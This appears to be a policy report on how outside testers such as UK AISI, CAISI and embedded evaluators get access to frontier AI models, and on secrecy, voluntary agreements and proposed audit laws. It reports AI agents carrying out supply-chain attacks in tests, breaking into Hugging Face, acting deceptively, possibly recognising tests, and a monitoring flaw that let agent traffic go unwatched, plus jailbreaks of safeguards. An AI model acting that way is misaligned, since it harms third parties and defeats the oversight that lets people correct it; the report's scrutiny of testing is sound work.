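OpenAI's card says Astra carried out supply-chain attacks at a rate of 12 percent in an early version of UK AISI's test, while the institute's own paper gives a rate of 29.2 percent. OpenAI's figure may have been the best available when it wrote the card, but a customer who relied on it would have thought Astra's attack rate in such a test was less than half what UK AISI eventually found.

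The accounts agree more closely on what happened after UK AISI clarified which targets were out of scope. The card reports 2 attacks in 500 runs and the paper reports 4 in 49, but the 49 runs covered only the ten scenarios, out of 100, where Astra had overstepped most often. If Astra had made no attacks in the other 90, its overall rate would have been about 0.8 percent, close to the card's 0.4 percent.

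A system card usually describes what the developer knew at launch, so later results can make it outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its underlying assumptions and to expire automatically when those no longer hold.

Developers sometimes report a result in the system card but soften or omit it in the launch announcement, as happened with UK AISI's findings on Claude Fable 5 and Astra. Careful readers of the cards could find the bad news, but many customers and journalists read only the announcement. Developers can easily prevent softened wording by printing the tester's own paragraph, as Anthropic did in Fable 5's card. Including that paragraph in the announcement as well would protect more readers.

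### Results without company names

UK AISI has published some of its most useful safeguard results without naming the products. Its December 2025 report, for example, didn't name the model whose biological safeguards were bypassed in 10 minutes or the one whose safeguards lasted more than seven hours. Any company that released a leading model in that period can let customers assume that its model was the one that lasted longer. The report also didn't list the systems in which the institute had found universal jailbreaks, so developers can avoid disclosing whether their products were among them.

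Leaving companies unnamed probably helps UK AISI keep its access. The institute can't compel a company to hand over unreleased safeguards, and a company that expects a low place in a public ranking has a reason to refuse. Publishing names could also show criminals which product to attack.

That risk seems small in this example. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, so criminals could have used it too. If UK AISI had named the seven-hour model, criminals would mainly have learned to try a different one.

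UK AISI does name models in other publications. It named GPT-5.5 when it reported its six-hour jailbreak of that model, and its 2026 tests of conduct compared named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have been willing to name the models in the conduct tests because those results might embarrass a developer but don't show criminals which safeguards are easiest to get past.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car safety. US government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data, so buyers can look up the car they want. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a weakness in an AI safeguard may help someone exploit it, a risk that publishing crash data doesn't carry.

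UK AISI could reduce that danger by naming a product only after the developer had repaired it or withdrawn it from sale. It could also give each company a code letter that stays the same in every report. Readers could then see whether one developer was weak in several areas, though they might soon guess which company was which because there are so few leading developers.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

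Until June 2026, CAISI published some of its own assessments. In May, the Commerce Department said the centre had completed more than 40, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's public reports included its comparisons of DeepSeek's models with American ones, the latest published on 1 May.

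*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from 9 June reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reports that administration officials then told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre continued to test models and share results inside the government. A month earlier, White House officials had told it to take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

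The Journal's account rests on unnamed sources. In the reply the Journal printed, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some officials saw the instruction as part of a contest over who would control model testing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, had argued for preserving the centre's power.

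In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross to reconsider (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA)'s expertise was critical for dealing with weaknesses in leading models, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He also pointed out that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

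Outsiders have little basis for judging CAISI's work without its reports. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found nothing, found flaws that neither it nor the companies disclosed, or focused on capabilities instead of safeguards.

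The dispute over Fable 5 shows what can happen when the government's testers don't publish. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards only from Anthropic, and couldn't check whether the company had left out any qualifications.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House's closer involvement could lead the centre to alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money. On 24 November, NIST published the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift, with comments due by 22 February. The centre is publishing again, but the draft covers evaluation methods and doesn't assess a particular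 model.

### The framework shown only to companies

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. On 4 August, White House staff went over the text with selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Companies outside the meetings didn't know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Axios expected the text to set rules for the government's early access to models, including on confidentiality and non-disclosure. The order requires the government to classify its tests of models' hacking abilities and doesn't require it to publish the framework.

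Critics objected mainly to the secrecy around the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark it uses to test models, but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. A White House spokesperson later said that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

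The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them. The administration calls the framework voluntary, but without the text, outsiders can't tell how much choice a company has.

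The lawsuit has produced many pages and very little information. By 15 September the government had released 132 pages, but nearly everything of substance was redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported. On 30 October it refused to release any part of another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which drew on the government's letter and its index of the documents:

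| What the government withheld | Dates | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged or internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security, which the government lists as the record on the framework's legal authority | 24 May | Privileged or internal deliberations |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same information-sharing law, and confidential business information |

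The index does show that by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, the government was telling AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access. This gives some support to Allen's claim about customers, although the government says it drew the names from lists the companies had submitted. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

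### What confidentiality can justify

Testers have good reasons to keep some material secret. A published jailbreak helps criminals until the developer blocks it, and may still work on other companies' models afterwards. Harmful answers that testers obtain, such as a workable method for growing a pathogen, remain dangerous even after the jailbreak is blocked. Companies may also share less with testers if they expect their classifier scores or internal doubts to become public.

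These are reasons to delay publishing an attack, to withhold dangerous answers permanently and to protect what a company revealed in confidence, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that a safeguard failed or how badly. Readers could tell from UK AISI's 10-minute figure, for example, how serious a failure was without learning how to repeat it.

Naming the product adds some risk, since criminals may search harder if they know someone has succeeded. For a closed product, this justifies delaying the announcement while the developer makes repairs. The one-month limit in the hypothetical test by Clymer and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point, with an extension if a repair failed. The case for delay is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting for a repair would keep businesses from learning about the weakness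 for as long as they used those copies.

A published failure need not end cooperation between a company and its testers. OpenAI kept working with UK AISI on GPT-5.6 and Astra after the public learned about the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. That is only one company's choice, and companies may still refuse future tests if testers publish the failures they find.

The American restrictions go further than these reasons justify. The government may need to classify the tasks in a hacking test, because developers could train models on published tasks and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry US agencies. CAISI could still publish a short statement saying that it tested a model's safeguards, for how long, and whether it got past them, but a blanket halt on assessments prevents this.

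The case for withholding the whole framework is harder to judge. If the seven pages include the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, some secrecy may be reasonable. Rules on who may take part and how long a review lasts seem much less sensitive, but the government says it can't separate any releasable part from the rest. A judge can read the records privately to check this.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the messages naming trusted partners, because foreign spies could pick targets from a list of organisations with early access to powerful hacking tools. That reason doesn't apply to the number of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

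## Voluntary agreements and refused access

Government testers need the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release. The American and British governments get this consent through voluntary agreements. In 2026 the US government began to influence whether American companies gave it to the British government.

### The American agreements

CAISI made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.

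A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do, without creating duties a court would enforce. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. It also mentions no deadline for handing one over, so a company that delivered its model the evening before launch would still have provided it before release.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

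Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the announcement doesn't commit CAISI to testing the safeguards on the finished product. NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary, so a company can choose not to fix a flaw.

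### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design another voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model and help the government choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

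CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the access as lasting up to 30 days before release. Under the order's wording, the 30 days actually end when the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. If partners received a model two weeks before the public, the government could have it 44 days before the launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would also be within the terms.

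The threshold concerns only hacking, so the scheme leaves out other dangers. A model that could guide a beginner through growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, however weak its safeguards. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

A developer that stays out of the scheme faces no penalty under the order, which gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It may also avoid embarrassment, because neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

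### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 request

The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that this followed an order meant to encourage voluntary collaboration. The order's licensing clause limits only what officials can do under its section on frontier models and does not change export law. A company that wants to refuse a voluntary request therefore has to consider how the government could use its other powers.

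Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Altman told staff about the planned limited release but wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model".

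OpenAI had just seen Anthropic's newest models banned, which may have made refusing look risky. But the source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that ban, so fear of a similar one can't be the whole explanation.

A limited release gives agencies time to test a model, and gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own systems with it. It also shuts out testers who rely on an ordinary customer's account. FAR.AI, for example, could not have included GPT-5.6 Sol in its leaderboard while only approved partners could use the model. UK AISI was in a better position because it was already working with OpenAI on the model's safeguards.

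Companies also had trouble predicting what the government would do. The administration lifted the ban on Anthropic's models less than three weeks after imposing it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the reversal as part of "recurring flip-flopping".

### The British arrangements

UK AISI can't demand access to a model either. In October 2025, a parliamentarian asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing mandatory. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the institute tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.

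Companies also benefit from granting access. AISI says its safeguard work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Narayan (2026), in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, said in March that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. A developer that refuses a test may release a system with the same flaws, which criminals could then find.

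Outsiders often can't tell which companies cooperate. Another parliamentary question, from January 2026, stated that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in a reply also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, explaining that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test and citing commercial and security sensitivities.

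The government has sometimes disclosed that UK AISI was given access to a model. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ministers announce access but not refusals, a company can refuse the institute access without the public finding out, unless someone leaks it.

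### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

In one publicly reported refusal, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The claim is hard to verify because the government doesn't list the models it receives, and earlier refusals or late deliveries may have gone unreported. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared US companies were becoming more protectionist.

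In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet the institute.

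De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne about the missing model that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when it came out. He also pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint quotes another passage, in which he wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

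If Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, it did not single out UK AISI. On 10 September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was only beginning to test the older Mythos 5 and did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

Access to Astra did not make up for the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, because testers can infer little about one company's model from results for another company's model. UK AISI also had particular reason to test Mythos 5.1 because its predecessor, Mythos 5, had taken most of the unauthorised actions in the July test on the live internet. The institute could not check before the launch whether Anthropic had corrected this behaviour.

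### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also involved in the GPT-5.6 request. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official told Politico that the developers are American and that the administration had applied the same policy to all new frontier models.

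The American government had moved far from its position in August 2024, when it planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the same two companies.

The official's reason has some merit. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes those flaws, and UK AISI's July incident showed that a government tester can lose control of the agents it is testing. But OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that month, so keeping a model inside the United States does not remove this risk.

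UK AISI can still test a model if the US government tests it first. Astra went through both the US review and UK AISI's tests before its public release. But the company has to allow enough time for both. If a model is ready 35 days before launch and the US government keeps it for 30, UK AISI has five days, about what it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, unless the company postpones the launch. A full US review could therefore leave UK AISI too little time to find anything but obvious weaknesses.

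The request also gave priority to the institute with less money. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. However, the NSA and other agencies take part in American tests alongside CAISI.

It is unclear how many models the request affected. ITPro reported that UK AISI would not get the models the two companies released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, but neither company confirmed this.

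### Access restored

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request within weeks, so American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release.

The next day, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He did not name the other models or say whether the institute had received Argon before its release. He was confident that the tests would go ahead, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

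Later publications show that the institute regained access to some of the models. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were among the eight on which Järviniemi and colleagues ran the supply-chain test. Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, so the delay may have done little harm. However, the institute can't rule out that the newer model had recognised the test. If the institute had found a serious problem, Anthropic's partners would already have been using the model.

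On 1 December, UK AISI published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the model took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, a test the institute had spent five months building. UK AISI tested the model without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, which suggests that OpenAI was still granting it special access. The article does not say whether UK AISI ran the test before the model's release.

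None of this prevents another refusal. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, had argued in September that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The reversal doesn't refute his argument, because the US government could make the same request of its companies again. Anthropic and OpenAI can each decline a test for their own reasons, but a US government request could lead both to withhold their models from the institute at the same time.

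### Whether testers soften their findings to keep access

A tester that depends on voluntary access has a motive to avoid upsetting the companies that grant it. It could leave out an unwelcome result, describe it mildly or stop attacking a model before finding the worst flaw. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". He was criticising the lack of power, which also gives a tester more reason to be polite to companies.

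UK AISI's published record suggests that it does not routinely hide bad results. It reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, and it named GPT-5.5 when it described a six-hour jailbreak. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the institute disclosed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models, which it named. The disclosure also exposed the institute's own mistakes.

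The access dispute did not silence the AI Security Institute either. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan announced that tests were under way, it published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project. The institute could have dropped the matter if it had been anxious to placate Anthropic.

Anthropic does not appear to have withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for its August disclosure. It also excluded other foreign organisations, and the White House wanted American tests to come first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the July incident, yet OpenAI gave the institute Astra soon afterwards.

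But a list of critical publications can't show what the institute left out. Many of its findings did the companies relatively little harm, because it often tested models with classifiers off, didn't name the products, or reported a jailbreak after the company had worked on a fix. As far as the public knows, the institute has never gone against a developer's wishes by announcing a serious failure before a launch, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

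Dependence on companies' goodwill seems to have affected what the British government says about them more than what the institute says about their models. Ministers won't list the companies that withhold models, and the government did not criticise Anthropic directly over Mythos 5.1. This restraint may have helped restore access, but it also protects companies from public pressure to cooperate.

Private testers have the same problem, and some have negotiated written protections. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, with exceptions such as customer data and model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question what the company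 removes. These terms should make METR less afraid to publish a bad result, but Anthropic still chose METR and decided how much access to offer.

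## Laws and proposals that would give outside testers firm rights

Outside testers rely on developers for access and time, and often for payment and permission to publish. A developer can also refuse a test. By late 2026, the European Union and Illinois had adopted rules on outside evaluation, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun letting evaluators work inside their companies. Researchers have proposed going further.

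### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. These evaluations should cover how well safeguards work and whether someone can get round them, which means attacking the safeguards as well as reviewing company procedures.

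The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the company shows that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions leave a good deal to the company's judgement. For example, a developer that releases a new model every two months could argue that each is about as safe as the last.

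The code makes it harder for companies that sign it to refuse outside testing, and its guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations gives testers more time than they usually get. But the developer still chooses the evaluators and normally pays them.

The European Commission has been able to use a stronger power since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access that may include source code, and fine a company that refuses. The developer has no say over who does the testing. The Commission can use this power to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It does not have to test every model before launch, so a model with a dangerous weakness could still reach customers before the Commission examines it.

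The Act also applies only to models that companies place on the EU market. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, so the Act may not have covered that release.

### Illinois, California and Britain

In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its protections against them. From 2028, the developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law.

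A company can describe its approach to outside testing without allowing any, and an auditor can check compliance without anyone attacking a safeguard. The auditor's findings will depend largely on what the company promises in its framework. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards for 20 days before every launch, but would struggle to show that it had broken a promise to allow outside tests "where appropriate".

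Current frameworks mostly use the second kind of wording. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which does so "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

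These scores measure only written commitments. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes far more access than their frameworks required. But an auditor can hold a company only to its obligations, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without clear justification.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks. It sets fines of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, which outside assessments could help them prepare. Another California measure, AB 1405, provides for a register of AI auditors, which can help people find out who does this work but doesn't give auditors the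 right to test anything.

Britain has no statute that obliges developers to let UK AISI test their models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester with access only to the model can't see those procedures.

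Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement dated 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A review of a company's procedures or a serious attempt to break its safeguards could fit either description. The accord is voluntary, so a company can still refuse outside testers.

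Anthropic started first, announcing a partnership with Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and giving METR its access in October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

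| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Scale or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access close to that of internal risk assessors |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards, including by red-teaming | Early stage, with more limited access than METR's |
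| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Chooses its priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
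| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of this work concerns how models behave and are controlled inside the company. Faculty's remit does include the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and SecureBio's review may touch on them. But OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Even if done perfectly, they won't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak in the product customers use.

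The companies also decide how much freedom each evaluator gets. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An evaluator in the lowest tier that finds something embarrassing still needs approval to publish it, much like a contracted tester before these schemes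 existed.

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company gave METR less scope to assess alignment than METR had proposed. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for, so these limits could hide the failures that embedding is supposed to expose.

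Information from employees may not reach the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo can publish information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, but no log showed this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not publish the claim. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

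OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it falls short of what Altman promised. The terms that critics quote support that conclusion. Yet Apollo's right to describe its limits is an improvement on 2025, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published what the government institutes had asked for and not received.

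Evaluators who spend months inside a company get much better access and more time than those who test for a few days before a launch. Anthropic's terms with METR also remove most of the company's control over publication. But either developer can choose a different evaluator next year, narrow the access or end the programme.

### Two proposals for lasting arrangements

Charnock and colleagues would turn these pilots into continuous assessments. Under their proposal, evaluators have the same access as employees who do comparable work, such as senior alignment researchers. A developer that denies a request must give a specific reason. The evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. A named senior employee must respond to the findings. Serious unresolved problems go to the company's board or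 another oversight body, and eventually to a government body.

This would deal with most of the weaknesses in access, time and publication. It would also help evaluators find flaws that depend on how a company's systems fit together, like the one METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. Changing one setting could make the monitoring system misclassify traffic from Anthropic's own AI agents, and that traffic was then much less likely to be monitored.

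However, the proposal relies on developers to volunteer, and some of its concessions to them are risky. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company could then allow a thorough investigation and withdraw after seeing the results. The clause would be tolerable only if the evaluators could still announce that the company had withdrawn and at what stage.

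Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who agree to voluntary assessment take on legal and reputational risks that those who refuse avoid. For example, courts can order a company to hand over an outside investigator's work, as happened to the bank Capital One with a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues don't propose compulsory assessment, but these risks are a good argument for it, because a common duty would expose every leading developer to them.

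Brundage and colleagues propose audits with a wider scope. Auditors would check a company's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour by its models, information security and harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine its staff, computing resources and decision-making as well as its products, and would choose their own measures of success rather than use the ones the company prefers. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as a failure. An auditor under this scheme could apply a stricter definition.

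The audit plan deals with payment more directly than Charnock and colleagues' model. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient firm, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

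To keep auditing standards high, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. To get developers to accept audits, they rely partly on customers and insurers. Governments would require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and require the sellers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. A developer that doesn't want those contracts could still decline an audit.

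### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers don't need an invitation to look for weaknesses through an ordinary account, but they often have to break the developer's terms of use to do so. The developer could close their accounts or threaten legal action, so some may avoid testing a product or keep quiet about what they find.

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to compensate people whom the research harms. For instance, if a tester's agent broke into a stranger's website, the owner should still have a remedy even if the tester is protected.

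The European code already gives outside testers limited rights. After a model's release, signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided that the evaluators don't endanger the public or misuse confidential data, among other conditions. A signatory can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days.

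This arrangement addresses both access and publication for the evaluators it covers, and its time limit resembles the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for repairing a dangerous jailbreak. But companies choose the evaluators from applicants, so someone who attacks a product without being chosen can't rely on the promise. A broader safe harbour would protect more people, but it would not give them the helpful-only models or classifier scores that make a test more revealing. Companies would also still struggle to tell researchers from criminals posing as them. Requiring researchers to report a weakness promptly and to publish no working attack before it is repaired would help companies tell the two apart.

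### Objections

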